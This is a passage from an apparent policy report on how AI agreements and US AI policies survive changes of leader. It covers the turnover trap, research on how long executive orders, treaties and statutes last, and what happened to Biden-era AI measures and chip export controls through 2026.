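Changes of leader can also endanger an agreement that both governments want to keep. A foreign rival does not know whether a new leader would fight over a disputed issue, and has reason to find out early, because a leader who gives way once may give way again for years. A simple sketch shows when a test is worth the risk. Let $r$ be the chance that the new leader would stand firm, $n$ the number of years the rival expects this leader to last, $v$ the yearly value of what a weak leader would concede, and $c$ the cost of a conflict. The rival gains by testing the leader if

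$$(1-r)\,n\,v>r\,c.$$

With $r=0.5$, $v=1$ and $c=3$, a leader who will probably serve four years is worth testing, but one who may lose office within two is not. A weak leader can do the same calculation, so has reason to act tough from the start. The rival cannot tell this bluff from real resolve without pushing harder. Researchers call this the turnover trap because neither side wants a war, but both take steps that make one more likely.

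Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, looked for the trap among strategic rivals, countries that see each other as threatening competitors, between 1918 and 2007. If new leaders get tested, disputes should escalate more often early in a leader's time in office and less often once both sides know what to expect. They found this decline only among democratic leaders whose supporters differed from their predecessor's and among autocrats who inherited their predecessor's coalition.

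Binghamton University's *Turnover test* reports Licht's explanation of why the pattern reverses between democracies and autocracies. A new democratic leader from the same party as the last one will probably behave in much the same way, so rivals have little to learn. A leader from another party is less familiar and will usually serve a full term. Autocrats who seize power may not last long and are often busy with enemies at home. Those who inherit a secure regime, such as Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000, can look abroad and need not follow their predecessor's policies. Inkstick's *The Leftovers Part I* adds that Wu, Licht and Wolford found democratic turnover somewhat less dangerous overall than autocratic turnover.

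The two dangerous types of successor can face each other. In 2017 Donald Trump, who had just replaced a president of the other party, exchanged threats on Twitter with Kim Jong-un, who had inherited North Korea from his father. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same pairing if a president from the other party took office in Washington and the Communist Party promoted a new leader from within in Beijing. One leader might test the other by delaying inspectors or running a training job slightly above the agreed limit. The other might respond more harshly than the violation deserved, to avoid looking weak. The agreement could then collapse even though neither leader had meant to leave it.

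### Polarization and foreign trust

Most of these data predate the recent growth in American polarization, and even the widest dataset ends in 2018. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds says that Brexit and the foreign policy changes of Trump's first term may be exceptions to a century of democratic stability. Mattes is more worried, arguing that if few voters remain in the middle, presidents have less reason to moderate their policies, and some may reverse their predecessor's decisions mainly because the other party made them. She adds that democratic backsliding would have a similar effect by weakening the courts and legislatures that now slow leaders down.

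Polarization could matter so much because it can reduce the overlap between successive leaders' supporters. Two coalitions that each contain a share $w$ of the voters must share at least $2w-1$ of the voters. That minimum is 20 per cent if each coalition needs 60 per cent of voters, and zero if each needs only half. The overlap in a two-party system therefore depends on people who change sides. When hardly anyone does, a new president's supporters may overlap as little with the last president's as a new dictator's would with the previous dictator's.

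Recent events support both views. In his first term, Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights. Yet Biden kept much of Trump's policy on China, including the trade war, and completed the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Trump had begun. Mattes attributes the continuity on trade partly to both men competing for the same blue-collar workers' votes. She expected it to last beyond the 2024 election, but in April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner that went far beyond those Biden had kept. US policy on the Paris agreement is closer to the pattern she feared, since Biden rejoined in 2021 and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office.

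Repeated reversals could make other governments trust American promises less, whichever party makes them. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth's finding that countries have larger reputations than their leaders is consistent with this. Mattes observes that cooperation usually requires upfront investment, such as retraining troops or moving production to different goods, which a partner will make only if it expects the benefits to last. A government that expects the next president to withdraw from an agreement may refuse to sign it. Data on broken agreements would miss this loss of trust, because there would be no agreement to break. The United States could then look reliable partly because it had made only the promises that were easiest to keep.

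Leeds says that sanctions work only if their target believes it can't hold out until the next leader lifts them. The same would apply to export controls on AI chips. If Chinese officials expected the next American president to remove the controls, they would have less reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for relief now.

### Which findings carry over to AI

AI restraint may be less stable than alliances, mainly because it has fewer organised defenders. Military officers and diplomats build their careers around alliances, and exporters know how much they would lose if trade fell. A limit on large training runs mainly benefits people who will never know which accident it prevented, while the companies it restricts know exactly how much it costs them. A successor who drops the limit may please a powerful industry and lose few votes. Promises to fund AI research or supply chips are more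 like the commitments in these studies, because the recipients will complain if the money or chips stop.

Hidden breaches would also distort this kind of evidence. Pilster and colleagues could count defections because soldiers left or changed sides in public, and UN votes are public too. A government that secretly trained a larger model than its commitment allowed would look compliant in similar data. If such cheating became more common after elections, researchers would wrongly conclude that turnover did no harm.

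UN voting is probably the closest legal match to an AI declaration. Mattes and Leeds included it partly because the executive decides how to vote and international law does not dictate the choice, and most AI declarations share both features. Democracies were steadier even in UN voting, so treaties and legislative approval cannot be the whole explanation. Overlap between the supporters of successive leaders probably accounts for some of the stability, but a pledge that depends on this overlap would be more fragile in a polarized country. Few voters care about General Assembly votes, so a new leader also gains little by changing them. An AI pledge could have the same protection while the public ignored it, but lose it once a candidate made the pledge an election issue.

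The finding that autocracies break more alliances after coalition changes does not imply that Xi Jinping's successor would abandon an AI agreement, because a succession within the Communist Party would presumably not count as a coalition change under the coding rules. The turnover trap is more relevant to China, because it is strongest for autocrats who inherit a secure regime. A rival would have more reason to fear that the two governments would misjudge each other in the next Chinese leader's first years than that the new leader would reject the agreement on principle.

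## Data on legal form: how long executive orders, statutes and agreements last

UN votes suggest that a policy can be stable without a treaty or statute behind it, but legal form could still matter for other promises. The United States is a good place to check because its government publishes lists of executive orders and international agreements, which researchers can use to work out when each one ended. Some kinds of instrument last much longer than others, but it is less clear that their legal form is the reason.

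### What raises an executive order's risk of revocation

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied a survival model to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The model estimates the chance that an order ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Each feature of the order, or of the politics around it, multiplies that chance by a fixed factor.

Thrower found that orders last longer if they rest on a statute, concern foreign policy or were issued under divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses of Congress. The explanation for the effect of divided government is that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which give a successor less to object to. Orders are also more likely to be revoked when the current president is ideologically further from the one who signed them.

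A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones. Presidents revoked 972 of them, which works out at about 1.5 per cent of the surviving orders each year. For an order that starts at this average risk, the manuscript's coefficients imply roughly the following:

| Change to an average order | Yearly risk of revocation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
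| It cites a statute passed in the previous year | 1.0% |
| It concerns foreign policy | 1.2% |
| The *New York Times* mentioned it | 1.8% |
| Revoking it would shift policy further, by about half the range in the data | 2.0% |

A recent statute therefore cuts the risk by about a third. Presidents are also more likely to amend such orders, so part of the difference comes from successors amending an order instead of abolishing it. Divided government at the time of signing made no clear difference in this version.

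The Congress that the *successor* faces seems to matter more. According to *Between Two Fires*, the odds of revocation are 86 per cent lower when the current president faces a divided government. Presidents need no permission to revoke an order, but Thrower explained in an interview with the Hoover Institution that a hostile Congress can retaliate by blocking the president's nominations or cutting an agency's money.

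### How one order distorts the count

In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed an order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, point out that this order accounts for about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive", but a survival model treats each revocation as a separate decision, all by the same president facing the same Congress. Removing outdated orders therefore looks like strong evidence about politics. In Thrower's own appendix, the main effects weaken when the 1986 order is left out.

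Lowande and Poznansky also found coding errors, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. Correcting these errors changed the results little, but changing the control variables could turn most of the political effects from positive to negative. The most robust result was the effect of disagreement between presidents, which is also what a foreign government most needs to know about.

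To avoid these problems, they looked only at whether a president revoked an order during the next presidential term. This happened to 11 per cent of orders. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government.

Counts differ on whether a change of party affects how often presidents reverse executive orders. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reports that the political scientist James Pfiffner found little difference in the yearly number of reversals after a change of party. But a yearly total includes routine revocations and can hide a change in which orders presidents choose to revoke.

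Lowande and Poznansky also calculate that about 75 per cent of executive orders have never been revoked. This is limited evidence of durability, because many of those orders have finished their work and remain only because nobody has removed them, and others are too recent to have faced many hostile presidents. Presidents can also change orders without revoking them. Between 1949 and 2013, according to *Between Two Fires*, presidents revoked, amended or superseded half of all the orders issued.

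### Effects that a successor cannot undo

An executive order's effects can also last after it is revoked. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had turned much of the equipment into scrap. In Michigan, the National Guard had blown up old armoured vehicles for target practice. Lowande and Poznansky found that Trump's revocation had no practical effect on which equipment the police received.

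One study of executive orders classifies an order as having lasting effects if it releases, moves or alters government property or staff, or assigns them to a particular purpose. Selling land or declassifying documents counts, but creating a task force or asking for recommendations does not. Presidents later revoked 21 per cent of the orders with lasting effects and 30 per cent of the others.

The classification is rough because it relies on what an order says, not on what happened afterwards. It also counts some decisions that a successor can reverse with some difficulty, such as setting aside land for target practice. But the trend is clear. Most executive orders had lasting effects in this sense until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has since the Reagan years. Modern presidents mostly use orders to set rules and start processes, which are easier to stop.

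This probably favours promises to speed AI up over promises to hold it back. If a president leases federal land for data centres, the buildings remain after a successor cancels the programme. If a government publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. But once a successor lifts an order that limits training runs, little remains of its effect except the time it gained. Restraint has lasting effects mainly where it destroys something, such as a dangerous dataset, or where companies have rebuilt their products around the rules.

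### Statutes and agencies

The usual advice to a president who wants a policy to last is to get Congress to pass it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example of a policy set by executive order instead. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama reversed it again in 2009. Each of the three acted within about a month of taking office.

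Repealing a statute often takes 60 votes in the Senate, so statutes probably last longer than executive actions. But Lowande and Poznansky note that researchers have given little explicit attention to how much longer they last, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Research on statutes alone shows that they are less permanent than their reputation suggests. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every domestic federal programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructured or ended them. It was more likely to do so when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created the programme. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue that laws are more likely to change later if they are divisive, or if they are complex and their effects are therefore hard to predict at the start. A law on frontier AI might well be both divisive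 and complex.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by the late 1990s, and that political turnover was a major reason. Even a long record of survival can be misleading. Lowande and Poznansky cite the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Environmental Justice as an example of durability, because it had outlasted two hostile presidents. In January 2025 Trump revoked the almost 31-year-old Clinton order that underpinned its work.

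### Treaties and executive agreements

American presidents can make international agreements in several ways. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement needs only a simple majority in both houses, and Congress has usually given that approval in advance through a broad statute. Presidents can also make some agreements on their own authority. All of these are equally binding under international law.

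Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 that appeared in the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Only 5 per cent were treaties in the American sense. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list, as 20 per cent did. In the manuscript version, Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and the president's support in the Senate.

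Nyarko's explanation is that a treaty signals commitment. Winning the votes of two-thirds of the Senate takes time and concessions, so only a president who means to keep the promise will try. If so, the signal should be strongest when the Senate is hostile. Nyarko's coefficients imply that treaties had a 73 per cent lower yearly risk of ending than executive agreements when the president had weak support in the Senate, and a 69 per cent lower risk when support was strong. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

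A successor never sent the signal, so the signal can reassure a foreign government about turnover only if the senators who voted for the treaty would later defend it. Nyarko does not test whether agreements are more likely to end after a change of president.

Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko ignores how long governments meant each agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four executive agreements on surplus farm goods, each for a limited time. In data like Nyarko's, every expiry would look like a failure, even though the two governments kept cooperating and updated the terms. In a sample of 76 agreements that included the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date.

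Short agreements can make cooperation last longer. Coffee exporters could not have settled on permanent quotas in 1962, because African producers were growing quickly and Latin American ones wanted to protect their shares. They accepted a temporary deal and renegotiated it three times. By 1983, Brazil's quota had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent of the total. Koremenos argues that governments should prefer limited terms when the future is very uncertain, as it clearly is with AI. A series of five-year AI agreements would therefore be reasonable, but each renewal would need the consent of whoever was in office.

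Swaine adds in *Samsons or Methuselahs* that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced it with something better. The list also includes "zombie pacts" that nobody uses any more. Both problems make an agreement's duration a poor measure of whether the United States keeps its commitments.

Oona Hathaway, a legal scholar whose work Nyarko disputes, argues that treaties are legally easier for a successor to leave, because a president can usually withdraw from a treaty alone but needs Congress to leave a congressional-executive agreement. Trump, for example, withdrew from the Open Skies treaty even though the Senate had approved it. Hathaway's argument and Nyarko's result could both be true if treaties are easy to leave but usually contain promises that few presidents want to break.

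### Does the form protect the promise?

The main difficulty in all these comparisons is that presidents do not choose legal forms at random. They may use executive orders and executive agreements for promises that have too little support to pass any other way, and those promises would be fragile in any form.

Comparing how long treaties and executive agreements last can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that promises with support from both parties have a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, that contested promises have a 50 per cent chance, and that legal form makes no difference to either. If 80 per cent of treaties but only 20 per cent of executive agreements have support from both parties, then 82 per cent of treaties will last ten years, compared with 58 per cent of executive agreements. Despite this gap of 24 percentage points, turning a contested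 executive agreement into a treaty would not make it any more likely to last.

Nyarko's figures suggest that this kind of selection is strong. The president's party held on average half the seats in the Senate when the United States signed these agreements, so nearly every treaty needed votes from the opposition. If the opposition later wins the presidency, the new president inherits a promise that many senators from their own party supported. Controlling for the number of seats does not remove this problem, because it depends on how the opposition felt about each agreement.

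In an interview with the Niskanen Center about the book *False Front*, Lowande discusses evidence that presidents often use unilateral action to claim credit. A president who mainly wants an announcement has little reason to spend months looking for votes. Orders issued for credit may also lower the average durability of executive action, even if a serious order could last.

Selection can also work the other way. A president who expects a successor to attack a policy has more reason to seek a statute or create effects that are hard to reverse. If presidents often did this, some of the most vulnerable promises would be made in the strong forms, and simple comparisons would understate how much protection those forms give. Swaine points out that the president does not always choose the form. In 2002, American senators insisted that an agreement with Russia on nuclear warheads be a treaty.

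A government therefore should not expect a contested AI pledge to last just because it moves the pledge into a stronger legal form. The process of passing it might help, though, because a president has to bargain with the other party to win a statute or a treaty, and may have to drop whatever that party would have repealed.

### An average order and a partisan AI order

The 11 per cent average says little about a well-known AI order that the two parties disagree about. Lowande and Poznansky's supplement makes a closer comparison possible. Their model without control variables implies these chances of revocation during the next presidential term:

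| Government when signed | Next president | Order without lasting effects | Order with lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Same party, unified government | 8% | 3% |
| Unified | Other party, divided government | 19% | 8% |
| Unified | Other party, unified government | 28% | 14% |
| Divided | Other party, unified government | 20% | 10% |

Biden's Order 14110 belongs in the last row, because Republicans held the House when he signed it and both houses when Trump took office. Since it mostly set tasks for agencies, it would probably count as an order without lasting effects. Its estimated risk was therefore about 20 per cent, nearly twice the average. Trump's Order 14179, signed under a unified government, would face a risk of 28 per cent if a Democrat took office in 2029 with a Democratic Congress, or 19 per cent if Congress were divided. These figures are rough, since the presidency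 changed party only ten times between 1937 and 2021.

Press coverage would raise the risk a little further, if the estimate in *Between Two Fires* is right. Even so, these figures would have led a foreign government to expect Order 14110 to survive. They leave out the most useful information, Trump's promise to revoke it. Keeping such a promise pleases a president's supporters whether or not anything changes in practice, so even lasting effects may not protect a prominent order from formal revocation. Once a major candidate has promised to revoke an AI order, a rival government should give that promise far more weight than the historical average.

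The historical rates may also be too low for current politics. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024) counts 42 executive orders in Biden's first 100 days, 21 of them aimed directly at revoking Trump's actions. Trump issued a list of 78 revocations in one day in January 2025.

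## The United States record: which AI policies survived January 2025

Executive Order 14110 was the only order on the January 2025 list of 78 revocations that dealt mainly with AI. Eleven other notable American AI policies were in place when Biden left office, and all survived the new administration's first week. Several ended or changed over the next six months. Policy on selling AI chips to China then changed direction twice under the same president.

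### What Order 14110 required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) consisted mostly of instructions to officials. Its strongest section concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

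The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to require developers of such models to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and how those weights were protected. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

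Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster that could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about eleven and a half days.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The section required only disclosure. A company whose model did badly in every test had to send the government the results but did not need permission to release the model.

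The order also gave the Commerce Department the same 90 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, had 270 days to write testing guidelines. The Energy Department was to build tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, and the Department of Homeland Security was to set up an advisory board on AI safety.

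### What agencies had finished by January 2025

Commerce began collecting reports from developers in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule making the reports quarterly. It never finalised that rule or the one it had proposed that January on foreign cloud customers. NIST published its main guidance on generative AI in July 2024. The White House budget office issued two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

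Revocation on 20 January removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty and the unfinished rules. At about the same time, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including its AI safety board. But NIST's finished documents stayed available, and companies could still use them.

The reporting duty lapsed just before it would have mattered most. By outside estimates, no model released before 2025 had clearly used more than $10^{26}$ operations in training. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably the first to do so. Commerce had collected information about plans, but the order ended before the government could require test results for a finished model of that size.

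### Two orders in four days

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes Biden's AI order in a single line, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening section justifies the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and regulation, but gives no reason that concerns AI. Besides the review of work done under the revoked orders, it directs the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

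Three days later, the White House explained in Order 14179 why it had dropped the AI order. The new order's text describes itself as revoking existing AI policies, but its operative sections revoke nothing, because the AI order had already been revoked. Instead, they require a review of the work done under the AI order and direct agencies to stop or change only what was, or might be, inconsistent with American dominance in AI.

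Reviewers had to find a reason to stop a task, so work that nobody objected to stayed in place. This helps explain why so much of the Biden programme continued after its central document was revoked. Many of the tasks were uncontroversial. Few officials of either party would object to NIST writing voluntary technical guidance, for example.

### Twelve instruments, from 2019 to 2026

| Instrument | Legal form | Who could undo it | What happened |
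|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (2019), on AI research and leadership | Executive order | President | Biden kept it |
| Order 13960 (2020), on federal use of AI | Executive order | President | Biden kept it; Congress put part of it into law |
| National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Statute | Congress | Kept |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Statute | Congress; Commerce controls the grants | Kept, but Trump changed the terms of some grants |
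| Chip export controls (2022 and 2023) | Agency rules | Commerce Department | Kept, then amended several times |
| AI companies' commitments (2023) | Voluntary pledge | Each company | Never revoked; partly replaced by a new accord in 2026 |
| Order 14110 (2023) | Executive order | President | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (2023) | Office within NIST | Commerce Secretary | Renamed in June 2025, with a narrower mission |
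| Memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024), on federal use and purchase of AI | Agency guidance | White House budget office | Replaced in April 2025, with much of the content kept |
| National security memorandum on AI (2024) | Presidential memorandum | President | Reviewed from January 2025; no decision announced that year |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Agency rule | Commerce Department | Abandoned in May 2025 |
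| Order 14141 (January 2025), on data centres | Executive order | President | Revoked in July 2025, but its central aim continued |

Order 14110, Order 14141 and the Diffusion Rule ended outright. All three were less than 15 months old when Trump took office, and Biden had issued two of them in his last week. The older instruments near the top of the table fared much better, including those a president could have cancelled with a signature.

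The table gives only modest support to the idea that a policy's legal form determines whether it lasts. The two statutes survived, as expected, but so did two executive orders from Trump's first term, which Biden had kept while revoking dozens of Trump's other orders. Twelve cases are too few for statistical analysis, and the older policies had already survived earlier opportunities to revoke them.

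Trump's Order 13859 directed agencies to prioritize AI research, and Order 13960 required them to publish inventories of how they used AI. Neither order restricted companies, and AI had barely featured in the 2020 campaign. Biden had nothing to gain by revoking them, and his officials based their own guidance on the inventories. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022. The 2021 change of president was as much a coalition change as the 2025 one, so the difference in outcome is probably due to what the orders contained and how well known they were.

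### What the two statutes protected

The National AI Initiative Act, which organises federal AI research, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI and Congress passed over his veto. CounselStack's annotated *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* now includes the revocation of Order 14110 as a note under the statute. But the act authorised spending only through fiscal year 2025, and Congress sets the programmes' actual funding each year, so a research law can stay in force for decades while its budget shrinks.

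In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, was horrible and that lawmakers should get rid of it. Congress kept the law, and that July it raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent. Many of the factories were in Republican states, and companies had already started building them.

The administration then changed how it used the money. In August 2025 it converted grants that Biden's officials had promised Intel into shares, giving the government about a tenth of the company. The same month, the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit that the previous administration had chosen to run chip research. The statute protected the subsidy from a hostile president, but a new administration could still reopen the terms a company had relied on.

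### Renamed offices and rewritten guidance

The Commerce Department, rather than Order 14110, created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. The institute looked easy to close because only a decision by the Commerce Secretary had established it.

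In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new mission dropped the broad language about safety but kept voluntary agreements with companies and testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also gave more attention to foreign models. The government had kept the office and narrowed its work, but a foreign government that looked only at the new name would have thought the United States had stopped testing AI for danger.

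The memoranda on federal use changed in a similar way. The budget office had 60 days to revise them and issued new guidance after 70, on 3 April 2025. The guidance kept the chief AI officers that Biden's memoranda had required in each agency, the public inventories, and a list of minimum precautions for risky uses. It merged Biden's categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights into one category of "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems before use and stop using any that did not comply.

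The new memorandum changed the deadline for the precautions much more than the precautions themselves. Biden's memorandum required agencies to have them in place by December 2024, while the new one gave agencies until April 2026. A person affected by a federal benefits system could therefore have waited 16 months longer for nearly the same protection.

The guidance survived partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the budget office to issue guidance on federal AI use. The office could change the contents of the memoranda, but it could not lawfully leave agencies without guidance.

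### Building data centres without the conditions

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to offer federal land for AI data centres, under conditions such as adding enough new clean power to match the centres' electricity use. Trump left the order in place in January but revoked it on 23 July 2025 with an order that speeds up data centre permits and also opens federal land to them. The next day, the Energy Department named four sites for data centres.

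The change was therefore a major loss for people who cared about the clean-power conditions but a very small one for developers who wanted land. Although the order was revoked, the government went on helping companies build data centres, in one of the smoothest handovers in American AI policy. The new administration kept the provisions that sped AI up and dropped those that restrained it, much as the earlier evidence on executive orders with lasting effects would suggest.

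The national security memorandum of October 2024 is harder to judge. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, and an accompanying framework forbade some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's review covered the memorandum, but the administration announced no decision about it in 2025. Much of the detail was classified, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were following the framework even while it remained in force.

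### Chip rules under one president

Export controls are the best comparison for the revocation, because both presidents kept changing them while in office. In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department blocked Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 Commerce blocked those too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. For more than two years, each major revision tightened the controls.

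The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended export controls to the whole world. It exempted 18 close allies, capped how much AI computing power most other countries could import, and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. By the end of the year, it had not published a formal repeal.

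The China controls, in contrast, did not change at all when Trump took office. The large changes came later.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for the H20 | Stops sales |
| July and August 2025 | The administration promises licences, then asks for 15 per cent of the revenue | Reopens sales |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government | Widens sales |
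| January 2026 | A Commerce rule replaces near-automatic refusal of H200 licences with case-by-case review | Makes the new policy official |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access to advanced chips | Tightens controls |

The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure. Within eight months, one administration had blocked H20 sales to China, allowed them, and then agreed to allow sales of the far stronger H200. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 during the same period, which further reduced the value of an American promise to sell.

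The November 2026 rule instead tightened controls. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes how a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country, a gap the rule was meant to close. The suspected example is Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore.

According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule targets companies based in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and makes chip sellers and data centres check who owns their customers. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies 90 days to get them. All five countries had faced caps under the Diffusion Rule. The administration has therefore brought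 back one part of the policy it abandoned in 2025, for a much shorter list of countries.

Agency rules are supposed to be harder to change than executive orders, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and answer comments. Export rules mostly skip these steps. Commerce issued the November rule without advance notice or comment, as a 2018 statute allows, and had issued the Diffusion Rule the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the bureau runs export controls. In practice, a president can reverse a rule issued without notice and comment about as easily as an executive order.

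A rival government that plans around American elections would have missed most of this. The repeated-game condition from earlier can include it. Let $h$ be the chance each year that a government abandons restraint while remaining in office, and assume as before that the other side sees it in time and that the agreement never resumes. Restraint then lasts only if

$$\delta(1-q)(1-h)\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

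With the earlier values of $\delta=0.9$ and $q\approx0.159$, the agreement can hold with an $h$ of up to 34 per cent if the temptation is mild ($T=5$). With $T=9$, it fails if $h is even 1 per cent, so a partner would have to be almost certain of the incumbent's steadiness before the next election was worth worrying about.

The chip record probably overstates $h$ for a real agreement on restraint. The United States had not promised China a stable supply of chips, and Trump's officials used the controls as a bargaining tool in trade talks, where they were useful because they could be changed. A president who had signed a pause and could point to what the other side gave in return would have more reason to keep it.

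These reversals are also partly connected to turnover. Biden's controls moved steadily in one direction, while Trump's went back and forth, so some of the instability after January 2025 came from the change of president. An election can make a government less predictable as well as reverse its policies, and counting revocations in the first hundred days misses the loss of predictability.

### A broken promise or an election result

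Order 14110 can be read as a long-term promise that the United States broke. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", and agencies had to assess the risks to critical infrastructure every year. Companies had started building compliance teams to meet these duties. The order was revoked after less than 15 months, so anyone who took it as a sign of how the United States would treat dangerous AI over the next decade was wrong.

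The other reading is that voters chose to replace the policy. Trump had promised since late 2023 to cancel the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, so anyone following the campaign could have expected the cancellation. On this view, keeping the order would have broken a promise to voters. In the earlier model of a successor's choice, $m$ represents the penalty for doing so.

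The wording of the orders favours the second reading. Biden's order sets out the policy "of my Administration", while Trump's Order 14179 presents its policy as that "of the United States". Neither phrase makes an order harder to revoke, but Biden made his commitment only on behalf of his own administration, so revoking it hardly counts as the country breaking a promise.

The mandate argument also has weaknesses. Most voters in 2024 were thinking about prices and immigration, and the AI promise was one line in a long platform, so their votes are little evidence that they wanted developers of the most powerful models to stop sending test results to the government. Because Trump revoked the order together with 77 others, the public reaction cannot show what people thought of this one either.

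For a foreign government deciding whether to hold back, though, the two readings lead to nearly the same forecast. A promise that one party makes alone and the other campaigns against lasts about as long as the government that made it. The readings differ mainly on whether the change should count against the United States in later negotiations. If voters had authorised it, it is little evidence about promises that both parties support, and the record of the CHIPS Act and the early chip controls suggests that those last longer.

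### What came back in 2026

For its first 16 months, the second Trump administration treated federal oversight of new models mainly as an obstacle. Then models became good enough at finding software flaws to worry its security officials. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some of them talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Officials drafted a much milder order and scheduled a signing for 21 May 2026, with technology executives due to attend.

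Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order on AI cyber threats. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead" over China, and Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the delay followed calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two texts. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30.

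The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) brings back part of what Trump had revoked, in a different form.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty | Compulsory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
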